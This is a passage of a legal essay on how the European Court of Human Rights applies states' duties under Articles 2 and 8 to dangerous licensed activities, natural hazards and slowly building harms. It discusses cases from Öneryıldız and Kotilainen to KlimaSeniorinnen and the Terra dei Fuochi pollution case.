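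Earlier cases about access to information involved people who had been refused it, but the divers had not been refused the tables. Strasbourg Observers takes the judgment to mean that a state must provide essential health information on its own initiative, either by compelling companies to be open or by supplying the information itself. The Court did not accept all of the divers' arguments, and it rejected a further complaint under Article 8. Two judges dissented in part, and Stoyanova cites their opinion when she warns that it may be unreasonable to expect a state to know of a risk while the evidence is inconclusive. Disclosure is a modest answer to that concern, because Norway could have told the divers that scientists disagreed without first deciding which of them were right.

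The applicant in the European Court of Human Rights case *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998) had much weaker scientific evidence. Her father, a Royal Air Force catering assistant, was present at four nuclear tests at Christmas Island in 1957 and 1958 and helped to clean up afterwards. She was born in 1966 and developed leukaemia at about four. Her hospital records listed his radiation exposure as a possible cause. She argued that the state should have warned her parents and monitored her health before the diagnosis. She relied on a veterans' association report of frequent cancers among the children of men who had been at Christmas Island.

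In *LCB v United Kingdom*, the applicant had not proved that her father had been exposed to dangerous radiation, but the European Court of Human Rights considered her complaint as if she had. It asked whether the state had done all that could have been required of it to prevent her life from being avoidably put at risk. The authorities would have had to act on their own initiative only if it had seemed likely at the time that her father's exposure created a real risk to her health. The Court was not satisfied that a man's exposure to radiation could cause leukaemia in a child he fathered years later, so her claim failed.

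According to a dissenting judge in *McGinley and Egan v. the United Kingdom*, a related case about test veterans, the European Court of Human Rights had thought it "perhaps arguable" in *L.C.B.* that the state would have had to inform the parents if there had been reason to believe the child was in danger. The North Sea divers had a stronger case because everyone knew that decompression could injure them, even though scientists disagreed about the long-term damage. In *L.C.B.* it was doubtful whether the activity could cause the disease at all. A regulator facing a new hazard may therefore have to disclose uncertainty about how harmful it is, without having to warn people about every suspicion.

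### Floods, mudslides and the margin of appreciation

In two Russian cases, the authorities had plenty of warning of the danger but did too little about it. Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, lay on two rivers known for mudslides. In August 1999 a mudslide seriously damaged the town's dam. Ten days later the director of the Mountain Institute, the state agency that monitored such hazards, called for emergency repairs and an early-warning system, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*. The authorities had not repaired the dam when mudslides struck the town again in July 2000. Eight people died, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

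In *Budayeva and Others v Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had not taken sufficient steps against mudslides in Tyrnauz, despite its broad margin of appreciation. The residents' complaint about their property failed. In principle, it is harder to hold a state responsible for a natural hazard. Stoyanova observes that the Court assumes human activities are more predictable than natural hazards and so asks more of states that allow dangerous activities. For a natural hazard, the Court looks for an imminent and clearly identifiable danger, particularly one that recurs in an area where people live, and the mudslides in Tyrnauz met that description.

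*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) concerned a flood in Vladivostok in August 2001. During very heavy rain, the operators of a reservoir released a large amount of water, which flooded homes downstream. The authorities had let people build on the flood plain and had failed to keep the river channel clear. The European Court of Human Rights treated the operation of the reservoir as a dangerous industrial activity, although rain had set off the flood. It found a breach of Article 2, the right to life, even though the applicants had survived.

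A wide margin of appreciation mainly protects a state's choice of methods. Stoyanova points out that the Court has never required states to take the most protective measure available, so an applicant does not win merely by proposing a better one. Russia could have strengthened the dam at Tyrnauz, moved people away or concentrated on early warnings. It did none of these adequately, so the margin protected it much less. A technical regulator would be in a similar position if it could not decide between two ways of containing a known hazard and used neither.

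### Whether the framework duty requires a real and immediate risk

On a narrow reading of *Öneryıldız*, a state breaches the framework duty only if its poor rules or supervision expose someone to a real and immediate risk to life. On a broad reading, poor rules or supervision breach the duty if the activity is dangerous and the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of the danger. Suppose a chemical store meets an outdated standard, but its tanks will corrode and become unsafe in fifteen years. On the broad reading, the regulator must improve the standard once it ought to know about the corrosion. On the narrow reading, it would breach its duty only once the tanks had decayed enough to put someone's life in immediate danger.

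The European Court of Human Rights' description of the risk at Ümraniye supports the narrow reading. Turkey had complained that the Chamber, which heard the case first, never tested whether the danger was real and immediate. The Grand Chamber replied in paragraph 100 that "neither the reality nor the immediacy of the danger" was in dispute, not that dangerous activities need no such test. In paragraph 101 it held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip. It also referred to "immediate and known risks" in paragraph 109, where it explained what was wrong with the regulatory framework.

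Other passages favour the broad reading. In paragraph 71 the Court applied the duty to protect life to any activity that may put life at stake, and above all to industrial activities, which it called dangerous by their very nature. In paragraph 73 it treated the contingency of the risk as one factor among others in deciding whether the state was responsible. In paragraph 90, when describing the rules a state must have, it referred to "the level of the potential risk to human lives". Paragraph 101 supports the narrow reading less than it first appears to, because the Court used the Osman wording there to explain why Turkey had to take "preventive operational measures", which belong to the operational duty.

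The history of the tip also supports the broad reading. When it opened, nobody lived within about 3.5 km, so it is hard to see whose life could have been at real and immediate risk. Yet the Court criticised Turkey for letting the tip open, as well as operate, in breach of the technical standards. A duty to have proper rules for licensing and setting up a dangerous activity would make little sense if it arose only once the danger was immediate. The broad reading therefore seems better.

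Stoyanova also supports it, noting that the Court has not attached a qualifier to the risk that a state must know about under the framework duty. In *Cevrioğlu v Turkey* (2016), where a child drowned in a water-filled pit on a building site, the Court referred to the potential risk to life. In her view, the duty to protect society in general applies all the time. The authorities need to have known of a general problem, and the applicant is one of the people it harmed. Her book on the subject appeared before the Court's climate judgment and does not cover climate change, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Climate Change and Positive Obligations in the ECHR* points out.

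Dissenting in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v Portugal* (2017), a case about a death after alleged medical failures, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque proposed relaxing the Osman test. A "present risk" would be enough where the authorities know, or ought to know, of a systemic failure. Stoyanova doubts that this is necessary, because the framework duty already covers systemic failures without requiring an immediate risk. She would keep the stricter test for operational measures, partly because these can intrude on other people's rights.

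No judgment has yet settled whether the broad reading is correct. The risk at Ümraniye was already real and immediate before the explosion, so the Court did not have to decide whether defective rules alone would have been enough for a breach. The asbestos and diving cases come closer to settling it because the judges focused on what the state should have known and done over many years. But the breach in *Vilnes* was of Article 8 rather than Article 2, and the only Article 2 breach in *Brincat* concerned a man who had already died.

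Even on the broad reading, an applicant has to connect the defective rules to her own harm. The Court can be flexible about this connection. In *Cevrioğlu* it accepted that a private individual was mainly responsible, but found it enough that the state's failure to carry out effective inspections of building sites was a relevant factor. The requirement of knowledge is harder to avoid. Stoyanova argues that the state's positive obligations follow a logic of prevention, which concerns dangers the state knew of or should have known of, and not the precautionary principle. *L.C.B.* fits this view well, but *Vilnes* fits it less well because the Court demanded caution where the science was unsettled.

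The choice between the readings would matter less if the Court always interpreted "immediate" as broadly as it did in *Öneryıldız*. The expert report in that case came almost two years before the explosion, and the Court held that the risk had existed long before the report. In *Fernandes de Oliveira v Portugal* (2019), by contrast, the Grand Chamber considered the days before a psychiatric patient's suicide and found no immediate risk, although he had attempted suicide less than four weeks earlier. On the narrow reading, the regulator of an ageing plant could not easily tell which timescale would apply.

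Whichever reading is right, a licensing regulator will often find it hard to claim that it did not know about the activity itself. Turkey argued in *Cevrioğlu* that it could not have foreseen the accident because the building work had only recently started, but the Court inferred from the building permit that the authorities knew about the site. In *Fadeyeva v Russia* (2005), about pollution from a steel plant, the Court required the state to produce detailed and rigorous data to justify leaving some residents with a heavy burden for the benefit of everyone else. But a permit does not prove that the regulator knew of every hazard in the activity. If a company had concealed a new hazard that no researcher had yet described, a claim under the framework duty would probably fail, unless the regulator should have had rules requiring the company to look for such hazards and report them.

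## Granting, supervising and withdrawing a licence

A company usually has to start looking for hazards and reporting them to the regulator when it applies for a licence. When the European Court of Human Rights reviews a decision to grant a licence, it concentrates on how the authorities reached it: whether they studied the danger, let the public see the results and gave neighbours access to a court. It seldom decides for itself whether an activity is safe enough. The Court has demanded more of authorities once a licence is in force, at least where officials had reason to doubt the licence holder and did too little.

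### Studies, public information and access to courts

In *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), ten people from the Bergama area of western Turkey complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a mine that used sodium cyanide to extract gold. Several of them lived in a village 300 metres from the mine. The environment ministry had approved it in October 1994, after an environmental impact report that took 27 months to prepare and a public meeting in 1992 where residents questioned experts. In May 1997 Turkey's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the permit did not serve the public interest. The soil was permeable and the area was prone to floods and earthquakes, so cyanide could reach the groundwater despite the company's safety measures.

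Turkish judges had found that the risk of seepage might last for twenty to fifty years, but Turkey argued in Strasbourg that the risk was hypothetical because it might materialise only in twenty to fifty years. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 applies, even if the danger is not imminent, when an environmental impact assessment has identified dangerous effects that are likely to reach people and are closely enough linked to their private and family life. Otherwise, it reasoned, the state's duty to take reasonable measures would have no effect.

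The Court set three requirements for complex decisions about environmental and economic policy. The authorities must carry out appropriate studies to predict the harm and weigh it against other interests before they decide. The public must have access to the conclusions and to information that lets people judge the danger to themselves. Anyone who thinks the authorities gave their interests too little weight must be able to go to court. But the authorities do not need comprehensive and measurable data on every aspect, so a regulator may license a technology that scientists do not yet fully understand.

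The procedure that led to the 1994 permit satisfied the European Court of Human Rights. Turkey lost because of what its officials did after the Supreme Administrative Court ruled against them. They took about ten months to order the mine to close. In 1999 the prime minister commissioned a report from ten scientists, who concluded that advanced technology had removed the risks or reduced them to acceptable levels. Several ministries then issued new permits, and the mine restarted in April 2001. Turkish courts suspended or annulled some of these permits, but in March 2002 the Council of Ministers approved the mine in an unpublished decision. The European Court held unanimously that Turkey had breached Article 8 and the right to a fair trial. InforMEA records the same result in *Öçkan v. Turkey*, another case about the mine.

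The Strasbourg judges objected that no lawful decision based on an impact report had replaced the one that the Turkish courts had annulled. They did not dispute the ten scientists' conclusions, which may have been correct. A regulator may presumably reconsider a refusal when the evidence changes, but it has to repeat the licensing procedure and cannot bypass a court's ruling.

### A new technology at Baia Mare

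The residents of Bergama had a Turkish judgment that called their mine dangerous, but Vasile Tătar and his son Paul, the applicants in the European Court of Human Rights' *Tătar c. Roumanie* (2009), had no such judgment. They lived about 100 metres from a plant in Baia Mare, Romania, where the company Aurul used cyanide to recover gold from old mining waste. The Romanian state was a shareholder in Aurul. The company's "closed circuit" process, which was new to Romania, was supposed to prevent any waste from escaping.

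The environment ministry's research institute had studied the project in 1993. Its specialists listed a dam collapse among the ways cyanide might get into the water, but they found no risk of poisoning as long as the company followed the rules and there was no accident. Romania issued the final environmental authorisation on 21 December 1999. Less than six weeks later, about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water escaped into the local rivers and flowed through Hungary and Serbia to the Black Sea. Hungary alone lost more than 1,200 tonnes of fish. The weather had been bad but not exceptional, and experts who investigated for the European Union's environment commissioner blamed the design of the ponds, the approval of building plans that did not suit the local climate, and poor monitoring.

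The applicants argued that the plant had made Paul Tătar's asthma worse. The European Court of Human Rights was not persuaded, because scientists did not know what dose of cyanide would aggravate asthma. It said it might have relied on probabilities if the applicants had produced convincing statistics, but a document from one local hospital about a rise in respiratory disease was not enough. The applicants could still win without proving that the plant had injured anyone, because the court held that a serious and substantial risk to their health and well-being obliged Romania to take reasonable measures, both before the plant opened and after the accident.

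The Court found a breach of Article 8. Romania had not assessed the risks properly before it authorised the plant, and it had not given residents the 1993 study, even at the two public meetings held a few weeks before the authorisation. It had also told them too little after the accident. The judges also invoked the precautionary principle.

The precautionary principle may have added little. Specialists had identified a dam collapse as a danger in 1993, so Romania would probably have lost under an ordinary duty to prevent known risks. The principle would matter more if officials had studied a new technology carefully and found only a disputed suspicion of harm. For regulators, the more practical lesson from the study is that an assessment that finds a plant safe as long as nothing goes wrong is of little use when the plant's main danger is an accident.

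### An unlikely explosion at Milford Haven

Alison Hardy and Rodney Maile first challenged two liquefied natural gas terminals at Milford Haven, a harbour in Wales, before anything had gone wrong. They feared that ships might collide in the harbour and release gas, which was unlikely but could have been devastating for people living nearby. A company had obtained the necessary consents in 2003 and 2004, and the couple's challenges in the British courts failed, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Does a risk of an explosion engage Article 8?* (2012) recounts. They argued that nobody had assessed the risk properly, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *European Court considers environmental safety risks*. They also complained that the authorities had not disclosed enough about it, as Panopticon's *Hazardous Activities* (2012) reports.

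In *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights examined a complaint under Article 8 about two liquefied natural gas terminals, although there had been no explosion. It found no breach. The United Kingdom had met its obligation because it had a coherent and comprehensive set of laws for such terminals and there had been extensive reports and studies of these two.

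Under *Hardy and Maile*, people who face an improbable disaster do not have to wait for it to happen before the Court will consider their case, but the judgment does less to help them win. The judges did not set a maximum acceptable probability for an accident that could kill many people, or decide whether the terminals were worth the risk. A state that has good rules and many studies has a strong defence. Neighbours would have better prospects if they could show that officials had overlooked a whole type of accident than if officials had only underestimated the probability of one.

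### Putting off the assessment

A regulator may want to grant a licence now and study its more distant effects later. *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v Norway*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in October 2025, concerned ten licences that Norway had granted in 2016, letting companies explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. A company that found some would need further approval, normally with a new impact assessment, before producing it. Two environmental organisations and six individuals complained that Norway had granted the licences without assessing how burning the oil and gas, much of which would happen abroad, would affect the climate. Norway's Supreme Court had ruled that this assessment could wait until production was in prospect.

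The European Court found no breach of Article 8. It held that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment, in good faith and using the best available science. For petroleum production, the assessment must at least estimate the greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel in other countries. The public must have a say while all the options are still open. Norway's assessment before 2016 was incomplete, but the Court accepted the delay because Norwegian law provided for a fuller assessment before production, when the state could still refuse approval.

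This reasoning suits petroleum because exploration releases little of the carbon that the applicants were worried about. It would not suit a laboratory that wanted to create a dangerous virus before assessing it, because the virus could escape during the research. Officials must also be willing to refuse permission at the later stage. A company that has spent heavily on exploration will press hard for permission to produce, and officials who encouraged it to invest may find it difficult to say no. Hold points in a nuclear licence postpone decisions in a similar way, and they protect the public only if the regulator is prepared to stop the project at one of them.

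### A licensed pistol in Kauhajoki

New facts may cast doubt on a licence after it is granted. In June 2008 a student at a vocational college in Kauhajoki, Finland, applied for a firearms licence. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), he falsely told the police that he had practised shooting with his father's gun. A detective chief inspector interviewed him and granted the licence in August, and the student bought a pistol. The police did not know that he was being treated for severe depression and panic attacks, or that the army had discharged him in 2006 because of mental health problems. Police elsewhere in Finland had learned in 2002 that he was planning a school shooting, but this had not reached Kauhajoki.

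On Friday 19 September somebody alerted the local police to videos the student had posted online of himself firing a gun at a shooting range. He had also posted English texts about war and dying, joined an online group named after the Columbine High School massacre, and called a documentary about the massacre "entertainment at its best". Several officers thought he was imitating the man who had carried out a school shooting in Finland less than a year earlier. The chief inspector was off duty, so they asked his replacement for permission to seize the pistol. The replacement agreed that afternoon, but the student had already left for the weekend.

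The chief inspector looked at the material himself on Monday and called the student in. They talked for about 15 minutes. The student explained that the English texts were song lyrics, and the chief inspector gave him a verbal warning and let him keep the pistol. The next morning the student killed nine students and a teacher at the college, and then himself.

A Finnish appeal court held that the chief inspector should have seized the pistol temporarily. Finnish law allowed the police to take a gun as a precaution if its holder had behaved disturbingly with it, even if he had broken no law. The court convicted the chief inspector of negligently breaching his official duty and sentenced him to a warning. But it acquitted him of grossly negligent homicide, because he had no concrete reason to expect a shooting and the student might have decided on it only after the interview. The victims' families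 also failed to get compensation from the state.

Nineteen relatives took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found no fault with Finland's firearms laws or with the original decision to grant the licence. It also agreed with the Finnish judges that the police could not reasonably have foreseen the attack. The student's posts contained no threats, and the Court saw a substantial difference between posting cryptic videos and committing mass murder. Because the police neither knew nor should have known of a real and immediate risk to life, the operational duty from *Osman* did not arise.

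This would normally have ended the case, but the European Court of Human Rights went on to ask whether Finland had observed a special duty of diligence. Earlier judgments had required particular care over people for whom the state was responsible, such as violent prisoners on leave. In *Gorovenky and Bugara v Ukraine* (2012), for example, the state was responsible when an off-duty police officer shot two people, because his superiors had given him a gun in breach of the rules. The Finnish student was not in the state's charge, but the state decided who could own a gun and on what conditions, and any misuse of a gun can be fatal. The Court therefore held that the authorities must intervene when they learn of facts that raise "concrete suspicions" about whether a gun owner still meets those conditions.

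The student's posts raised such suspicions. Seizing the pistol was a reasonable precaution that the police had already considered, and it would not have interfered significantly with anyone's Convention rights. The Court accepted that one official's error of judgement is not enough to breach the right to life under Article 2, but it thought this failure went further and found Finland in breach.

The operational duty in *Osman* depends on the authorities' knowledge of a danger to someone's life. The special duty of diligence differs crucially because it can be enough that officials have a concrete reason to doubt whether somebody should still hold something dangerous.

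### Judge Eicke's dissent

Judge Tim Eicke thought the case should have ended once the Court had found no real and immediate risk. In his *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Eicke* (2020), he warned that tragedies tempt judges into regulatory overreach, because with hindsight they can always devise a rule that would have prevented the last one. European countries already regulated guns strictly, and the European Union's gun homicide rate was 0.24 per 100,000 people, compared with 4.46 in the United States.

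Eicke also denied that the earlier cases supported the new duty. In *Maiorano and Others v Italy* (2009), the authorities had released a prisoner serving a life sentence for exceptionally cruel crimes, and had received warnings that he was preparing to commit murder. The Finnish student had never been in custody, nobody had established that society needed protection from him, and the warnings about him were much vaguer. In the earlier cases the state had created the danger, by releasing a known criminal or giving a police officer a gun without proper checks. Eicke saw no basis in Article 2 for extending this approach to people of apparently good character who hold licences for guns or "other potentially dangerous equipment or activities".

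Eicke's remaining objections were practical. A gun owner who loses his weapon because of something he posted online would have to prove that he is not dangerous, which is hard. The police would have to respect the owner's rights while knowing that the state might have to pay compensation if they were too lenient. Eicke called this a lose-lose situation. He accepted that a national parliament could let the police seize guns on slight grounds, but he did not think the Court should impose such a rule on every member state.

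Pekkarinen (2020), in *An Endeavor Towards More Situational Positive Obligations Stemming from Article 2*, defends the majority. She thinks the judgment continues the line of cases that began with *Mastromatteo*, and that Eicke's objection loses much of its force because the Court set no precise new requirements. But a vague duty is harder for the police to follow, which somewhat weakens her defence. Pekkarinen herself complains that the Court never explained how much evidence amounts to a concrete suspicion, and criticises it for ignoring the information from 2002 that never reached the local police.

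Finnish law and the events of that Friday provide a better answer to Eicke. Finland's parliament had already given the police a precautionary power with a low threshold, and a Finnish court had ruled that the chief inspector should have used it. Four days before the attack, without the benefit of hindsight, his own colleagues had obtained permission to seize the pistol. The judges in Strasbourg were largely holding Finland to its own safeguard. The burden on the gun owner is also smaller than Eicke suggests. A licence applicant has to satisfy the police that he is fit to own a gun. A temporary seizure puts the owner back in that position until the police have made further inquiries, and they can return the gun if they turn out to be wrong.

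The state had played some part in creating the danger, because the student could not lawfully have owned the pistol without its licence. The relatives had challenged the decision to grant the licence, and the courts found no negligence. But on 22 September the chief inspector chose to leave the licence in force after he had seen the videos.

This answer works less well in a country whose police can seize a licensed gun only after a crime, because there would be no equivalent safeguard to neglect. But the Court said that states must create adequate safeguards as well as apply them, so a complaint there would probably have to rely on the framework duty. Eicke is also persuasive about causation. The majority accepted the Finnish finding that the failure to seize the gun had not caused the deaths, yet it found enough of a causal link to award one applicant damages for losing his mother's financial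 support. The Court's general test is whether a reasonable measure would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. Taking away the student's only known gun seems to meet that test, but the judgment does not clearly explain how this fits with the Finnish finding.

### An illegal rifle in Osijek

The Court applied the same duty four years later, in a case about an unlicensed gun. In August 2003 an anonymous neighbour told the police in Osijek, Croatia, that a local man had fired an automatic rifle outside his house and threatened to kill his mother and grandmother if they reported him. Officers later found him drunk and carrying a gas pistol. On 1 September three officers searched his house for about thirty minutes and found nothing. The man said he had hidden the rifle in a carpet, which none of the three could later specifically remember unrolling.

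Four days after the search, the regional organised crime department told the local police that the man reportedly kept weapons in his attic, and asked them to investigate further. The local police replied that they had already searched the house. On 12 October the man shot his former wife's brother dead with an automatic rifle, and a stray bullet killed a twelve-year-old boy who was cycling past.

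In *Svrtan v. Croatia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights again found no point at which the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to the victim's life, but it held unanimously that Croatia had breached the special duty of diligence. The police could have questioned the man about his weapons, interviewed the people who lived with him or checked the house again, but they did none of these. The Croatian courts had rejected the parents' compensation claim because the parents could not prove that the search had been faulty. The European Court considered that requiring this proof placed an excessive, if not impossible, burden on people who had taken no part in the search.

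*Svrtan* makes it harder to dismiss *Kotilainen* as a reaction to one school shooting. Only two of the seven judges had sat in both cases, and this time nobody dissented. *Svrtan* also shows that the duty does not depend on a licence. Croatia banned private ownership of automatic rifles, so its police were enforcing a ban and had no permit to withdraw. A licensing regulator could face the same argument if it ignored credible reports that an unlicensed company was handling a dangerous substance. However, the Croatian police knew much more about this man than the Finnish police had known about the student. The judges also stressed that Croatia had emerged from war only five years earlier and that illegal weapons were widespread, so the ruling may apply less fully in more ordinary conditions.

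### Other licensed dangers

Part of the reasoning in *Kotilainen* would apply to almost any licence for something very dangerous. The European Court of Human Rights treated firearm use as a dangerous activity and relied on principles from cases such as *Öneryıldız*. It based the special duty on the state's power to set and uphold the conditions of ownership, and on the high risk to life if someone misuses a gun. A regulator of explosives or dangerous pathogens has the same kind of power over something that may be even more deadly. Suppose an inspector learns that a laboratory has falsified safety tests on the air filters that keep a lethal virus inside the building. Perhaps nobody is at real and immediate risk that day, but the inspector has a concrete reason to doubt that the laboratory meets the conditions of its licence. If *Kotilainen* extends beyond firearms, the regulator should step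 in.

No judgment applying the duty in this form has yet extended it beyond firearms. The Court's wording refers only to firearms, and both killers used their guns deliberately. Eicke pointed out that terrorists increasingly use vehicles as weapons, and that states commonly license those too. The Grand Chamber has declined to decide whether driving is a particularly dangerous activity. If judges do extend the special duty, they could plausibly limit it to activities in which a single failure can easily kill and for which the state requires a check on each licence holder's fitness. That would cover pathogen laboratories and explosives stores, but probably not ordinary drivers.

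The police in both cases also had a particular person to investigate. A licensed company is just as easy to identify, and in some respects the regulator should find it easier to investigate. The European Court of Human Rights did not expect the Finnish police to obtain the student's medical records routinely, because patients have a strong interest in confidentiality. A company may have trade secrets, but it can hardly claim the same privacy for a reactor's inspection records. The people a licensed technology puts at risk differ more from the victims in the two cases. However, neither the students in Kauhajoki nor the boy in Osijek had to be identifiable in advance for the special duty to apply, which would help people who live near a dangerous plant or use a widely sold product.

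Competing rights are likely to be the main difficulty. In *Kotilainen*, the Court thought that seizing the pistol would not significantly interfere with anyone's rights, and the Finnish police could do it on slight grounds. But closing a chemical plant may put hundreds of people out of work, and closing a power station may leave homes without electricity. The Convention also protects property, and in *Tre Traktörer AB v Sweden* (1989) the Court treated the withdrawal of a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol as an interference with it. A regulator with doubts about a large plant could therefore reasonably begin with a smaller measure, such as an urgent inspection or a limit on output, but under *Kotilainen* it would find doing nothing much harder to justify.

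Even on this wider reading, the special duty would cover only some remote risks. It suits a danger that is unlikely on any given day but becomes more serious when a company breaks the rules. It is much less useful against a company that meets every condition of its licence while using a technology that may prove harmful in twenty years, because the regulator has no reason to suspect the company of anything. A complainant would have to argue that the conditions are too weak, or that nobody properly studied the long-term danger before the licence was granted.

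## Harm that builds slowly under scientific uncertainty

A factory can comply with every condition of its licence while its pollution slowly shortens people's lives. There may be no deaths yet, and doctors may be unable to say which of the factory's neighbours will fall ill. Before the European Court of Human Rights can consider whether the state has breached the neighbours' right to life, it must decide whether Article 2 applies to them. It does this with a test of "real and imminent risk", which is worded almost the same as the Osman test but has a different purpose.

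### When Article 2 applies to the living

The Grand Chamber set out the test for when a survivor can rely on Article 2 in *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v Romania* (2019), a case about a road accident survivor. He normally can if an activity by its very nature put his life at real and imminent risk and he suffered injuries that looked life-threatening. If the activity was dangerous enough, he may not need to have been injured at all, which is how the residents of Vladivostok could rely on Article 2 after the flood of 2001.

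The Osman test matters only once Article 2 applies, as it plainly did to the killing of Ahmet Osman's father. The test of real and imminent risk, used to decide whether Article 2 applies, concerns the applicant's own situation and in principle does not depend on what officials knew. If an undetected leak from a chemical works has poisoned a town's wells, the residents' lives may be at real and imminent risk, so Article 2 applies. But if the regulator could not have known about the leak, it did not breach its operational duty.

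The consequences of failing each test also differ. A survivor who cannot show a real and imminent risk, and whose injuries did not endanger her life, has no case under Article 2 and must usually rely on Article 8 instead. An applicant who fails the Osman test loses only her argument about specific protective steps and can still complain about poor regulation.

### Heatwaves in Switzerland

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, an April 2024 judgment by the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a danger that grows over decades. An association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, whose average age was 73, and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They argued that heatwaves threatened their lives and health.

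In paragraph 509 the Court treated climate complaints as complaints about activities that can, by their very nature, endanger life. It relied on evidence linking climate change to higher mortality, which no government had given it reason to doubt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had found with medium confidence that human-made climate change increases deaths from heat, and with high confidence that older adults are among the people at highest risk. But the Court added in paragraph 511 that Article 2 requires a real and imminent risk to life and does not protect a population in the abstract from every possible climate harm.

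Paragraph 512 defines a real risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, and an imminent risk as one that is close in space and in time. The Court cited the Vladivostok flood case for closeness in space, because it had mattered there whether each applicant was at home when the flood came. It cited *Brincat* for closeness in time. In that case, most of the sick asbestos workers could not rely on Article 2 because their illnesses were not life-threatening. The definition does not include a minimum probability.

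The Court then adapted the test to climate change in paragraph 513. Judges must take account of the grave risk that the harm will become inevitable and irreversible, and of the likelihood that it will grow more frequent and severe. Presumably the Court worried that people who had to wait until the danger was close would be too late to prevent it. The Court still required "an element of material and temporal proximity", but it said that if an individual meets the strict standing conditions for climate cases, a serious risk of a significant decline in her life expectancy should make Article 2 apply. This suits slow harm because judges can assess a loss of life expectancy without predicting when anyone will die.

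The Grand Chamber did not apply this test. The four women had not met the standing conditions, and the Court thought it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failures had consequences grave enough for Article 2. It examined the association's complaint under Article 8 alone, explaining that the principles under the two articles are very largely the same. Paragraphs 507 to 513 are therefore guidance from the Court's highest formation, but the outcome did not depend on them.

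### What Switzerland should have done

Under Article 8 the European Court of Human Rights recognised a right to effective protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. A state's main duty is to adopt and apply rules capable of limiting both the existing effects and the potentially irreversible future ones. States have a reduced margin of appreciation over their commitment to fighting climate change and over the goals they set, and a wide one over how to reach those goals. They must cut emissions to net zero within, in principle, three decades. When the Court reviews a state's policy, it considers whether the authorities have had due regard to the need to:

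- set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, along with a carbon budget (the total amount the country may still emit) or an equivalent figure;
- set intermediate targets;
- show whether they are meeting those targets;
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- act in good time and consistently.

The state must also help people adapt to the most severe or imminent effects, publish the information it holds and consider the public's views. The Court judges the policy as a whole, so one shortcoming is not necessarily a breach.

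The Court found that Switzerland had breached Article 8. Swiss law required a 20% cut in emissions between 1990 and 2020, although the government had found in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40%. The actual reduction averaged about 11% between 2013 and 2020. Voters rejected a stronger law in June 2021, a stopgap ran only until 2024, and the intermediate targets in a new Climate Act began in 2031, so no law set targets for 2025 to 2030. Switzerland had also never calculated a carbon budget, and the Court was not convinced that it could have an effective framework without quantifying its emissions limits in some way.

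Darian Pavli, a judge at the European Court of Human Rights, argues in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that the duty to reach net zero is close to an obligation to achieve a result. Other international courts have tended to require only due diligence from states. The Court could be so demanding because governments had already agreed on a temperature goal and scientists could convert it into tonnes of carbon. It judged Switzerland largely against the country's own promises and figures. It would have no comparable standard for judging a regulator's response to a slow-building danger that has no agreed limit.

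### Judge Eicke's objection

Judge Tim Eicke, who had also dissented in *Kotilainen*, argued in an opinion attached to the European Court of Human Rights judgment that the majority had moved, without justification, from activities that put someone's life at real and imminent risk to those merely *capable* of putting it at risk. In his view, the connection between Switzerland's alleged failures and a threat to any particular woman's life was plainly too remote for Article 2. He also pointed to a passage in *Tănase* that the majority had not discussed. Under that passage, when a real and imminent risk is not evident, the applicant's injuries matter more and must have put her life in serious danger. None of the women had suffered such injuries.

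Eicke has a good point about the precedents. If asbestos workers with damaged lungs could not rely on Article 2, it is hard to see why a healthier person could rely on it because of a future loss of life expectancy. But this matters less for the result because the Court found a breach only of Article 8. The Court had accepted since *Taşkın* that Article 8 can apply to dangers that are not imminent.

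Eicke also objected that *Tănase* had set out the test to decide when a state must provide an effective judicial response after someone nearly dies, and had not tied it to the duty to have protective rules. He used this to argue that the majority had no basis for requiring new legislation. But applicants could use the same point against him. If the test governs only the judicial response, a state could owe people proper regulation of a dangerous activity before the danger is imminent, which is the broad reading of *Öneryıldız*.

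Eicke's argument about Article 8 is less persuasive. The Court does not hear complaints about hazards that are part of life in every modern city, and he thought the effects of climate change had become such hazards. By that reasoning, a state would owe its people less protection as the harm spread to more of them.

### Three decades of toxic waste

The European Court of Human Rights first applied the new definition to pollution nine months later, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case concerned the provinces of Naples and Caserta, where criminal groups, companies and residents had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades, much of it hazardous. The smoke gave the area its name, Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires). The area covers ninety municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants, just over half the population of the Campania region.

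A parliamentary inquiry reported in March 1996 that Italian authorities had known about illegal dumping of hazardous waste since at least 1988 and had no plan to clean it up. It also cited a health authority's finding that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities. In October 1997 an informer told a second inquiry that hazardous waste was buried across parts of the region, but the state kept his statements secret until 2013. In 1998 the second inquiry called for research into whether the waste was causing the cancers. In 2000 prosecutors seized a dump containing buried barrels of toxic waste, and the authorities responsible for decontamination said they did not know where in Italy to put them. Two medical journals reported in 2004 that cancer mortality had risen in parts of the area. Italy adopted its first legislation aimed at the problem in December 2013.

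In Strasbourg the Italian government did not dispute that the pollution was serious. It argued that Article 2 did not apply because cancer has many causes and the applicants could not prove that waste had caused theirs.

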